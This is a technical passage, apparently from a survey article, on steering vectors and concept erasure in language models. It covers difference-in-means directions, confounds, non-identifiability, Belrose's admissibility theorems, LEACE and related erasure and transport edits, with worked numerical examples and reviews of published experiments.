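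Correcting for covariance reduces the influence of plausibility here but does not remove it. Suppose that the coordinates vary independently within each group, and that noise gives each of the first two a variance of 0.25. Differences in plausibility add 3² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.89 to the variance of the second. The first two entries of w are then 1/0.25 = 4 and 1.2/2.14 ≈ 0.56, so validity raises the score by 4 and plausibility by about 1.7. The discriminant still uses plausibility because it helps to predict the label in these data.

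### Logical validity and plausibility

Language models confuse logical validity with plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families on 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. Half of the syllogisms had conclusions that are true in the real world, and all 64 types of premises appeared with both true and false conclusions.

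When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered without reasoning first, it recognised 100% of valid arguments as valid when their conclusions were plausible, but only 61% when they were implausible. It recognised 98% of invalid arguments as invalid when their conclusions were implausible, but 68% when they were plausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two gaps the content effect, which was 0.348 here.

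They computed one mean difference from the model's judgments of validity and another from a task in which the model called single statements true or false. For both, they took activations at the last token before the answer and grouped them by the model's answer. At some late layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector reversed nearly all of the model's judgments of validity. That result alone could reasonably suggest that the vector was the model's direction for validity.

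But the plausibility vector also reversed judgments of validity at some late layers, and the validity vector reversed judgments of plausibility. In the two models examined most closely, these vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 at the layers where steering worked well. By comparison, vectors for whether an instruction is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector.

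The overlap could come from the grouping, because the model's answers were unbalanced even though the syllogisms were balanced. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, the accuracies above would mean that 68% of the arguments the model called valid had plausible conclusions, against 33% of those it called invalid. With d = 0.35, the validity vector would contain about a third of the plausibility vector even if the model represented the two properties separately. However, this imbalance nearly disappears when the models reason step by step, because they make far fewer of these errors. Across all the models, the similarity between the vectors did not differ significantly with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the grouping is probably not the main cause.

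The answer word is harder to rule out as an explanation. The examples are grouped by the model's answers, so the groups always differ in the word the model is about to write, and "valid" is close in meaning to "true". The vectors may partly represent that word, because they come from the token just before the answer and work best in late layers. The two comparison vectors show that the overlap is not common to every two-way question, but their answers are not as close in meaning to "valid" and "invalid" as "true" and "false" are.

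Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the model's own representations of validity and plausibility overlap. If so, perfectly balanced data would show the same overlap, and it would be a property of the model instead of an error in δ. A correlation across 57 combinations of model and prompt supports their conclusion. The content effect was larger where the vectors were more similar, by about 0.06 for every 0.1 of similarity (p = 0.017). But step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without making the vectors less similar, so the overlap cannot fully explain the effect.

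They also found a vector that weakened the bias. They took the average activation in the validity task, subtracted the average in the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. They regard this as further support for their account. But the prompts for the two tasks also differ in their instructions, their length and whether they contain premises. The formula for δ gives the vector a term for each of these differences, and any of them might have reduced the bias.

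### What careful design can rule out

Supporters of these methods reply that, under the same formula, setting a confound's d to zero removes it. Balanced designs and contrast pairs both do this, and contrast pairs do it even for properties that nobody noticed, as long as both members of a pair share them.

If the data are already unbalanced but the researcher has recorded the confound, they can correct the estimate by subtracting means within subgroups. In the example, they would compute one mean difference among arguments with plausible conclusions and another among those with implausible ones, then average the two with equal weight. Plausibility does not vary within either subgroup, so its term cancels. This correction is impossible when a property always changes with the concept, such as the word "not" when every false statement is a negation.

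Testing the direction on data built differently can reveal confounds that the researcher missed. Suppose that 30% of valid arguments and 70% of invalid ones in a new dataset have plausible conclusions, and that the two groups are equally long. Along (1, 1.2, 0.8), the valid arguments would score 0.44 lower on average than the invalid ones, because 1 − 0.4 × 3.6 = −0.44. The test works only if the new data break the link between the confound and the label. The measure of success also matters, since Marks and Tegmark's vector from likely and unlikely text steered truth judgments about as well as some vectors from true and false statements. A failed test does not prove that the direction tracked a confound, because a model might represent the same concept by different vectors in different contexts.

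Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a set of checks for contrast pairs made by minimal edits, such as two versions of a message that differ in how respectful they are. His purpose is to help social scientists measure how one quality of a text affects readers. For m pairs with activation differences Δᵢ, he computes

S = (1/m) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

and keeps its first few eigenvectors, which are the directions that account for most of the squared length of the differences. The matrix S is the sum of δδᵀ and the covariance of the differences. If the differences are all nearly the same, there is one main direction and it is close to δ.

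The checks then ask whether:

- a few directions account for most of the differences;
- random halves of the pairs, and pairs from different contexts, give similar directions;
- scores along the main direction rise when people or a model rate the edited text higher on the concept;
- those scores are related to changes in length, sentiment or topic, or can predict a different concept.

Sood combines the results to judge whether the directions are clean, noisy or absent. If they are absent, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. A validity vector that also predicts plausibility would do badly on the final check.

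The check for length and similar properties tests for a correlation across pairs, so it misses any property that changes by the same amount in every pair. If every edit that makes a message more respectful also adds exactly three words, the change in length is constant and cannot correlate with anything, even though length contributes most consistently to δ in this case. Researchers should therefore also check whether the average change in each such property is close to zero.

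### Other directions with the same effect

Even when the data have no confounds, it can be hard to tell whether a vector is the model's representation of a concept. Researchers often conclude that it must be if adding it makes the output express the concept, but Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many other vectors would have the same effect. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable from the model's output, meaning that the output is compatible with more than one vector, even if vectors that differ only in length are treated as the same.

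Let h be the activation at the chosen layer, v the steering vector and α the strength of the push. The later layers turn h + αv into logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small push,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so to this first-order approximation v + v₀ has the same effect on the logits as v. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors point in different directions but have the same effect.

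Venkatesh and Kurapath state this as a proposition with three assumptions. The functions that produce the activations and turn them into logits must be differentiable almost everywhere. The prompts must vary enough that different levels of the trait produce distinguishable activations. J must be nonzero, since otherwise steering could have no effect. They do not assume that the prompts are free of confounds or that the model represents the trait linearly.

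Vectors with the same effect can point in very different directions. If the formality of the output depends only on h₁ + h₂, then adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4) to the activations raises it equally, even though the first two vectors are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many perpendicular vectors could have the same effect, but if n of them have length 1, each has at most 1/√n of the effect of the best vector of that length. With a hundred such vectors, each would need to be at least ten times as long as the best vector to match its effect.

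The three assumptions are not enough for the proof. A model's vocabulary is larger than the number of coordinates in an activation, so J has more rows than columns, and zero may be the only vector it maps to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions have very little effect on the logits, but this makes the vectors only nearly equivalent. J also changes with the prompt, so even if each prompt has a non-zero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, there may be no single v₀ that works for all of them. The proposition therefore holds if a single non-zero v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt, and even then only for the linear approximation.

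Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions have no effect by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. They found at most 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, whatever the model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they vary little could also still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that J sends to zero.

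### The evidence from two models and five traits

Their experiments used the same two models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed δ from 50 contrast pairs at the middle layer and used existing classifiers to score the steered text. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

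Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to δ made little difference, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This test is weaker the longer δ is, because the addition would turn a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only 6 degrees.

The cosine similarity between δ and the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores from the two vectors differed by a Cohen's d of at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were more than 120 degrees apart, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

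Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different vectors can have equivalent effects, but it may be that neither vector changed the scores much. Cohen's d would be small in that case too, because here it compares one steered text with another, not with unsteered text. Also, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, if the vectors had strong effects, some of the ten pairs should push the trait in opposite directions and produce large differences.

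Other results fit their conclusion less well. When they tried 50 perpendicular directions for each trait and model, the average difference exceeded their threshold for three of the ten trait-model pairs. On prompts similar to those used to compute the vectors, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so noise alone should not make it larger.

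For formality in Llama, adding δ moved the logits a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 64. The perpendicular vector therefore had about half the effect of δ.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which the distance from δ to δ plus a perpendicular vector was only 0.47 to 0.73 of the distance from δ to a random vector of the same length. Most of this gap follows from geometry. Replacing δ with a random vector removes one vector and adds another, so the total change is about √2 times as long as the change from adding one alone. If every direction had the same effect on the logits, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower because δ moves its logits more than a random vector does.

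There is better evidence that different vectors can steer about equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The prompts contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from all seven kinds moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and no kind was clearly the best.

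In his thesis on the same experiments, Braun reports that behaviours that were easy to steer with vectors from one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with vectors from the others. But the vectors' effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some kinds of prompt they were negatively correlated. Behaviour on particular questions could therefore distinguish between the vectors, even though average behaviour could not single one out.

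This weakens the common inference that if adding a vector produces a trait, the vector must be the model's own direction for that trait. It is not an objection to steering, and Venkatesh and Kurapath themselves describe the limitation as "representational, not functional".

This also does not make δ arbitrary. Researchers compute δ from activations, not from the output, and it has exactly one value for any two groups. If the shift model is correct, θ may contain a part that later layers do not use, and δ will contain that part too. Arora and colleagues found such unused structure in the differences between months, which a probe could detect but a steering test could not. An additional requirement can also select one vector from many with the same effect. For a given J, for example, exactly one is the shortest. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requirements such as sparsity, but they did not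 test whether these recover the model's own direction.

### Averages that match no input

Pairing the eight points in reverse order showed that a mean difference need not match the difference within any pair. Suppose four contrast pairs give the differences below. Each difference has length 5, but their average, (0.5, 0), has length only 0.5.

| Difference within the pair | Cosine similarity with the average | Distance between members | Distance after adding the average |
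|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 5 | 4.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0.8 | 5 | 4.6 |
| (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| (−3, −4) | −0.6 | 5 | 5.3 |

Adding the average difference to the member without the property moves it closer to its partner in two pairs and further away in the other two. If we reverse the last two differences, to (3, −4) and (3, 4), the average becomes (3.5, 0), and adding it moves the member closer to its partner in all four pairs.

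When the differences are equally long, a high ratio of their length to the length of their average is a sign that they largely cancel. This ratio is the reciprocal of their mean cosine similarity with the average. In the table, the ratio is 5/0.5 = 10 and the mean similarity is 0.1. After the reversal, the ratio is about 1.4 and the mean similarity is 0.7.

### Which behaviours can be steered reliably

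Braun tested whether this cancellation explains why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. He used the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat assistant's behaviour and attitudes. In one question, for example, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, he computed δ at layer 13 from 250 pairs and added it while the model answered 500 other questions.

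He measured success by the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. His three measures were the average change in this gap, a ranking of the behaviours by how steeply the gap rose as he increased the multiple of δ, and the share of questions on which the gap moved the wrong way. Steering moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

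Steering worked better where the individual differences had a higher average cosine similarity with δ. It also worked better where the two groups were further apart along δ, relative to their spread. Both relationships were statistically significant for all three measures using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. The two predictors were correlated with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

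The lengths of the differences varied by a similar amount, relative to their average, for all the behaviours, so this variation did not explain the failures. The differences were on average about twice as long as δ for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Since the lengths varied little within each behaviour, these ratios correspond to mean cosine similarities with δ of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, δ accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of the individual differences.

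The relationship with the size of the effect may partly reflect the length of δ. Where the differences cancel, δ is shorter, and Braun added it without rescaling, so those behaviours were steered less strongly. The share of questions on which steering backfired is better evidence, because a shorter δ in the right direction should still move the answer the right way.

Braun warns that his results are correlations, and that a consistent linear representation of the behaviour in the model might produce both the agreement and the successful steering. His comparison of prompts suggests that agreement alone is not enough for successful steering. Adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more closely but did not clearly improve steering. The test questions used the same format as the simplest prompts, which may have put the other prompts at a disadvantage.

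Those prompts increased agreement because every difference for a given behaviour included the same contrast between an instruction that encouraged the behaviour and one that discouraged it. A confound that appears in every pair makes the differences agree, so close agreement cannot show that δ represents the intended concept.

Braun also measured separation along the linear discriminant direction w and along the weights of a logistic regression. Separation along the difference-in-means direction δ was significantly correlated with separation along the logistic regression direction, but not with separation along w. He concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction is used to measure it, but the lack of correlation with w makes this conclusion less secure for w. He fitted w to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured separation on those same activations, which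 can look well separated along w even if their labels are random.

Braun expects the results to carry over to other models that use a fixed steering vector. He cites Tan and colleagues, who found that behaviours that were easy to steer in this model tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat too. Both models are old, and in both studies the model had to choose between two answers, so the results may not apply to longer text.

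### Noise, several directions and nonlinear effects

Supporters of the difference in means can answer that the method can work even when agreement is low. Under the shift model, each difference is θ plus noise, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to θ. If the noise is about four times as long as θ, each difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with θ, but the noise still averages out over many differences.

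Low agreement therefore has two possible explanations. If the cause is noise around a constant vector, most similarities with the average should be positive, and averages from different topics should approach the same vector as the researcher adds pairs. If the property has opposite effects in different contexts, some similarities should be clearly negative, and the averages from those contexts should stay apart.

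Sood's first check would not distinguish the table's four difference vectors from the version with two of them reversed. Reversing Δᵢ changes the sign of both factors in ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, so S stays the same. His comparison with ratings of the concept could distinguish the two versions, because two pairs in the table move the opposite way along the first coordinate.

If the concept has several directions, the researcher can compute a separate mean difference for each context or keep several eigenvectors of S. In the table, the first two pairs average (4, 0) and the last two average (−3, 0). Either average is more useful than the overall average of (0.5, 0), but the researcher must know which kind of input the model is processing to choose between them. Each separate average is also noisier because it uses fewer pairs.

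A nonlinear effect can leave no difference in means. Suppose a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so δ and w are zero, although multiplying the two coordinates identifies the property perfectly. Adding a fixed vector also cannot turn one group into the other. For example, adding (0, 2) moves (1, −1) to (1, 1), where the property is present, but moves (−1, 1) to (−1, 3), where neither group has any points.

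Steering in such a case requires a change that depends on the activation. Braun describes a fixed vector as the simplest of a range of possible rules for changing activations, and mentions methods that use a matrix instead. A matrix can move different activations in different directions, but it has many more parameters to estimate, so it can overfit a small dataset. Braun is unsure whether agreement among the differences would predict how reliably those methods work.

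## What the theorems guarantee about editing and erasing

A researcher who adds δ to an activation rarely knows which direction the later layers use. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that under one weak assumption, δ is still the safest direction to add. Related theorems describe how to remove a concept from activations and how to turn one group's activations into another's.

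Belrose's argument allows for imperfect labels. Some may be wrong, or the network may use a slightly different concept, such as what most people believe instead of what is true. The argument assumes that the network reads its concept with a linear score, s(x) = β·x + c, and that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would. The researcher knows neither β nor c.

### Predictors that beat a constant

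A loss measures how badly a score fits a label. The argument requires the loss to be convex, which means that replacing several scores with their average never increases the average loss. The loss must also be monotonic, which means that raising the score never increases the loss when the property is present and never reduces it when the property is absent. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, meets both conditions.

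Belrose calls a linear predictor admissible if its expected loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant predictor, which gives every input the same score. Her first theorem states that every admissible predictor has β·δ > 0. This means it scores inputs with the property higher on average than inputs without it, because β·δ is the first average minus the second.

To prove this, suppose that β·δ is zero or negative, and change the scores in two steps:

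1. Replace each score with its group's average. The loss cannot rise, because it is convex.
2. Replace both group averages with the overall average. Scores with the property rise or stay the same, and scores without it fall or stay the same, so the loss again cannot rise.

Every input now has the same score, so the loss is at least that of the best constant predictor. The original loss was at least as high, so the original predictor was not admissible.

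For the eight points, δ = (3, 0), so β·δ is three times the first weight. Every admissible predictor therefore has a positive first weight, but its second weight can have either sign.

The second theorem is a converse. If β·δ > 0, then for some positive k and some c, the predictor kβ·x + c is admissible. With cross-entropy, we can start from the best constant and increase k from zero. If p is the proportion of inputs with the property, the expected loss initially changes at the rate

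−p(1 − p) β·δ

This is negative, so a small enough k gives a lower loss than the constant. The rescaling matters because large weights can produce confident mistakes that raise the loss above that of the constant.

Belrose states the converse for every convex monotonic loss, but her proof requires a differentiable loss whose slope is not zero at the best constant. Without these conditions the converse can fail, as it does for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. For a predictor's score s, this loss is max(0, 1 − s) on inputs with the property and max(0, 1 + s) on inputs without it. Suppose that 10 inputs have the property, all with an activation of 1, and 90 lack it, half with an activation of 0 and half with an activation of 1. The difference in means is 0.5, but no predictor beats the constant −1. Even at an activation of 1, the best score is −1, because inputs without the property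 outnumber those with it by 45 to 10. The converse does hold for cross-entropy, and the first theorem holds for both losses.

### The safest direction to push

An additive edit replaces x with x + au, where u has length 1 and a is positive. The score changes by a(β·u), so if β were known, the best u would point along β. When β is unknown, one can choose the u that gives the largest worst-case increase in the score over all admissible predictors. This u is δ/|δ| by Belrose's third theorem.

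Her proof splits β into a part along δ and a perpendicular part, β⊥. The first theorem guarantees that the part along δ is positive but does not restrict β⊥. This β⊥ has no effect on β·u when u is parallel to δ, but for any other u, a large β⊥ in the wrong direction could make β·u as negative as we like.

This proof has a gap because it assumes β⊥ can take any value. The converse shows only that a predictor is admissible after rescaling. Rescaling may shrink the predictor's weights, so an admissible predictor with a very large β⊥ may not exist.

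The conclusion survives. Let d = δ/|δ|, let u be any other vector of length 1, and take β = d − u. Then

β·d = 1 − u·d > 0

β·u = u·d − 1 < 0

The first line means that some positive multiple of β is admissible, and this rescaling does not change the sign of the second line. So pushing along any direction other than d lowers the score of at least one admissible predictor, while pushing along d lowers none of their scores.

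In the eight-point example, w is the better detector, but moving an activation along it can be riskier than moving it along δ. Suppose the network's weights are proportional to (1, 3). The average score is then 9 without the property and 12 with it, so this predictor is admissible after rescaling. Adding δ = (3, 0) raises the score by 3, but adding (3, −3), a step along w, lowers it by 6.

### A guaranteed sign but not a guaranteed size

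A push along δ has no guaranteed minimum effect above zero, because by making k smaller we can find admissible predictors whose scores rise by as little as we like. Even when the weights β are known, a push along δ can be inefficient. The ratio of its effect to that of the best push of the same length is the cosine similarity between δ and β. For the eight points, this ratio is 0.71 if β points along w and about 0.01 if β is (1, 100).

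The guarantee also implies that adding δ shifts confounds. If a linear score for food is higher on average among positive reviews, adding δ raises that score by exactly the difference between the two groups' averages.

A linear readout is a strong assumption. Adding δ changes a linear score by the same amount, β·δ, for every input. But Braun found that steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of questions, so their scores cannot have been a single linear function of the activation. The Jacobian gives a linear approximation for small δ, but the theorem does not show that the Jacobian's weights are admissible at each activation. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the sign of the effect on a real model's output.

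### Erasing a concept

Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept to make a system fairer or to see whether a model depends on it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if all the groups have the same mean.

For two groups and cross-entropy, this follows from the theorems about editing. If the means are equal, β·δ is zero for every β, so no predictor is admissible. If they differ, choosing β = δ makes β·δ the squared length of δ, which is positive, so by the converse an admissible predictor exists.

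The theorem does not apply to accuracy or AUROC, because they are not convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can be informative by AUROC even when both groups have the same mean. Suppose that four inputs with a property score 1, 1, 1 and −3, while four without it all score 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives the score no weight. But the AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight inputs correctly.

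Many edits make the means equal, including replacing every activation with zero. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the edit with the smallest mean squared change among affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. Their solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W is the matrix that whitens the data using their total covariance, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For two groups, P projects onto the direction of Wδ. The formula whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts this part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

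With two groups and an invertible covariance, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

The edit uses w to estimate how much of the concept is present, then removes that amount along δ. Covariance enters because the formula has no access to the label and must estimate it from the activation. We could replace w with any v for which v·δ is not zero, and the means would still become equal. The mean squared change would then be

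|δ|² Var(v·x) / (v·δ)²

Minimising this is equivalent to maximising Fisher's criterion, so the best choice is w. Every such edit moves activations along δ, and choosing w only makes the movement smaller. Changing how we measure lengths therefore multiplies the size of all these edits by the same factor, so w is still the best choice.

If the label y is known for every input, no estimate is necessary. In another post for EleutherAI, Belrose shows that the smallest edit is then

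x′ = x + (p − y)δ

With groups of equal size, this adds half of δ where the property is absent and subtracts half where it is present. The table shows three edits applied to the eight points.

| Edit | Where (x₁, x₂) moves | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Project out δ, keeping the mean | (4.5, x₂) | 7.25 |
| LEACE, without labels | (x₂ + 2.5, x₂) | 3.25 |
| With labels | (x₁ + 1.5, x₂) if absent, (x₁ − 1.5, x₂) if present | 2.25 |

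All three remove the difference in means. Projecting out δ also removes the effect of sentence length on the first coordinate, which the other two preserve. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordinary projection is the LEACE edit if the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The paper describes the usual way of erasing by steering as a special case of LEACE, but raw activations rarely meet the conditions for this equivalence.

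The correction made a large difference in the original experiments. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023, erasing them with the correction raised prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. An older method that does not adjust for correlations raised the error to 3.26, which is worse than guessing tokens by their frequency alone (2.90). Without the correction, Belrose and colleagues would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

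### Why using the labels can backfire

Although the edit with labels is smaller, it can leave a new trace of the label. Suppose that the activations are 0, 0, 0 and 2 without a property, and 0, 1, 1 and 2 with it. The difference in means is 0.5, so the edit adds 0.25 in the first group and subtracts 0.25 in the second:

- Without the property: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25.
- With the property: −0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.75.

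Before the edit, both groups contained the values 0 and 2. After it, their means are equal but they share no values, so a nonlinear classifier could separate them perfectly. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The EleutherAI post therefore recommends the edit mainly for models whose weights will not change afterwards. LEACE cannot add information about the label in this way, because its output depends only on the activation.

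EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* gives the best edit that depends only on the activation but does not have to be affine. If f(x) is the probability that the property is present given x, the edit for two groups is

r(x) = x − [p(1 − p) / Var(f(x))] (f(x) − p) δ

This edit also moves activations along δ. If the activation completely determines the label, as it does for the eight points, this edit is identical to the one that uses labels. However, f is hard to estimate in a space with thousands of dimensions.

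### Equal means within larger groups

Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can leave it readable within parts of the dataset. In a study by He and colleagues, a hospital wants to share numerical summaries of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube. Many patients have both a collapsed lung and a chest tube.

Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung. After erasure, let a collapsed lung change some linear score by b and a tube change it by a. Equal group averages then require

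a + (0.8 − 0.2)b = 0

If b = 1, then a = −0.6. The tube has no effect on the overall average score, but it lowers the score by 0.6 among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing this difference too would require a = 0, which would force b = 0, so the score would no longer detect a collapsed lung. He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises for any linear score when the two labels are associated.

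They also found this in practice when they tested four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable in all four models among images with the same value of the other attribute. In the X-rays, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose equalising the means within each diagnosis instead. This keeps more of the useful signal, but the diagnosis itself can then suggest who has a tube.

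### Equal means with different spreads

A concept can also affect the spread of activations without changing their mean. Suppose one coordinate is −1 or 1 without the concept and −3 or 3 with it, and averages 0 in both groups. Then δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing, but checking whether the coordinate is more than 2 from zero still identifies the concept correctly every time.

Even when two groups overlap on every coordinate, many small differences in spread can together separate them. If both groups are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best rule based on one coordinate is right about 74% of the time. With a hundred such independent coordinates, the squared length of the activation averages 100 in one group and 900 in the other, and the groups almost never overlap. A neural network can compute a rule based on squared length, so linear erasure does not prove that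 later layers cannot use the concept.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much of a concept remains after linear erasure in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text and paired each of 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families with each of three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 used an image model and 40 attributes of faces, each tested with two sets of other attributes that the edit was supposed to preserve. After each erasure, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to recover the concept, and compared its accuracy on new data with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

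On the text settings, the network was on average 18 to 19 percentage points above that baseline after LEACE, and it came within half a point in only 5 of the 39 settings. On the images, LEACE and two iterative methods left the network 4 to 7 points above the baseline. Differences in spread account for much of the remaining gap in text. Also removing the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most reduced the average gap to about 9 points.

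Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier for the concept and moves each activation a small step to weaken the classifier's signal. It steps only in directions in which nearby natural activations vary, so that the edited activations stay realistic. Combined with LEACE and the covariance correction, this brought the average to 0.0 points in the 37 text settings where accuracy on a second task fell by no more than 3 points. A similar method without the restriction left an average of 9.8 points and met the 3-point limit in only 30 settings.

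The result of 0.0 is probably somewhat optimistic, because *MANCE* chooses the best step of each iterative method using the same held-out data on which it reports results, and the network that checks the erasure resembles the classifiers that guided it. Neither problem affects the figure for LEACE, which makes a single edit. But a network trained to recover a concept can show only that the information remains, and *MANCE* does not test whether the language models use it.

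### Moving one group onto another

Adding δ maps one group's distribution exactly onto the other's only if the two distributions differ only by a shift, so they must have the same covariance and shape. This condition holds for the eight points, and for the shift model if u has the same distribution in both groups.

Even without these conditions, adding δ is the smallest edit that makes the means match. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for affine edits that change only the group without the property. For the means to match, the average change must be δ. The mean squared change equals the squared length of the average change plus the variance of the changes, so it is smallest when every activation moves by δ and the variance is zero.

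If the groups have different covariances, Σ₋ without the property and Σ₊ with it, a shift leaves the spread wrong. Singh and colleagues show that the smallest affine edit that matches both the mean and the covariance is

x′ = μ⁺ + A(x − μ⁻)

A = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2)

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without the property, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 with it. Adding δ moves an activation of 1 to 5. The affine edit moves it to 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, so it stays one standard deviation above its group's mean. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the edit just adds δ.

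The formula also solves a problem in optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution onto another with the least movement. When both groups are Gaussian, this map minimizes the mean squared distance that points move. If they are not Gaussian, it still matches the means and covariances but generally not the rest of their shapes. Unlike adding δ, the map can depend on the choice of coordinates, because stretching the space changes which movements are short.

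In tests on older models, matching covariances usually helped. Singh and colleagues edited the last layer of GPT-2 large during text generation, changing only activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The estimated probability of a toxic continuation fell from 0.25 to 0.16 when they matched the means, and to 0.09 when they also matched the covariances. Both edits made the text less predictable to a larger model, raising perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0 with the means matched and to 30.7 with the covariances matched too. In a separate experiment on bias between dialects, matching the covariances had no clear benefit.

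### Replacing one concept with another

An affine edit can also exchange two groups. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the smallest edit that reverses the covariance between activations and a label moves each activation twice as far as LEACE does:

r(x) = x − 2 [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

For the eight points, this swaps (0, 0) with (5, 0) and exchanges the other points in the same way. The two groups trade places, even though the formula does not use the labels.

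A swap is unsuitable if a researcher wants to replace horses with motorcycles but keep the motorcycles. *MidSteer* therefore uses separate labels for the source and target concepts, which need not cover the whole dataset. Let a be the covariance between the activations and the source label, b the covariance with the target label, and Σₓ the total covariance. The smallest affine edit that gives the source label the covariance b is

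r(x) = x + [a·Σₓ⁻¹(x − μ) / (a·Σₓ⁻¹a)] (b − a)

The bracket estimates how much of the source concept is present, and the edit adds that multiple of b − a. If the target covariance b is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE. Each covariance depends on how common its concept is as well as on the difference in means. Matching covariances therefore gives the source concept the target's mean difference from all other inputs only if p(1 − p) is the same for both concepts. The theorem also doesn't require the edit to leave activations of the target concept unchanged.

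Gaintseva and colleagues applied the edits to SDXL, an image generator, and used another model to score how well each image matched a concept. All the methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. For prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7 with *MidSteer* but fell to about 53 with the symmetric swap and with ordinary reflection along δ.

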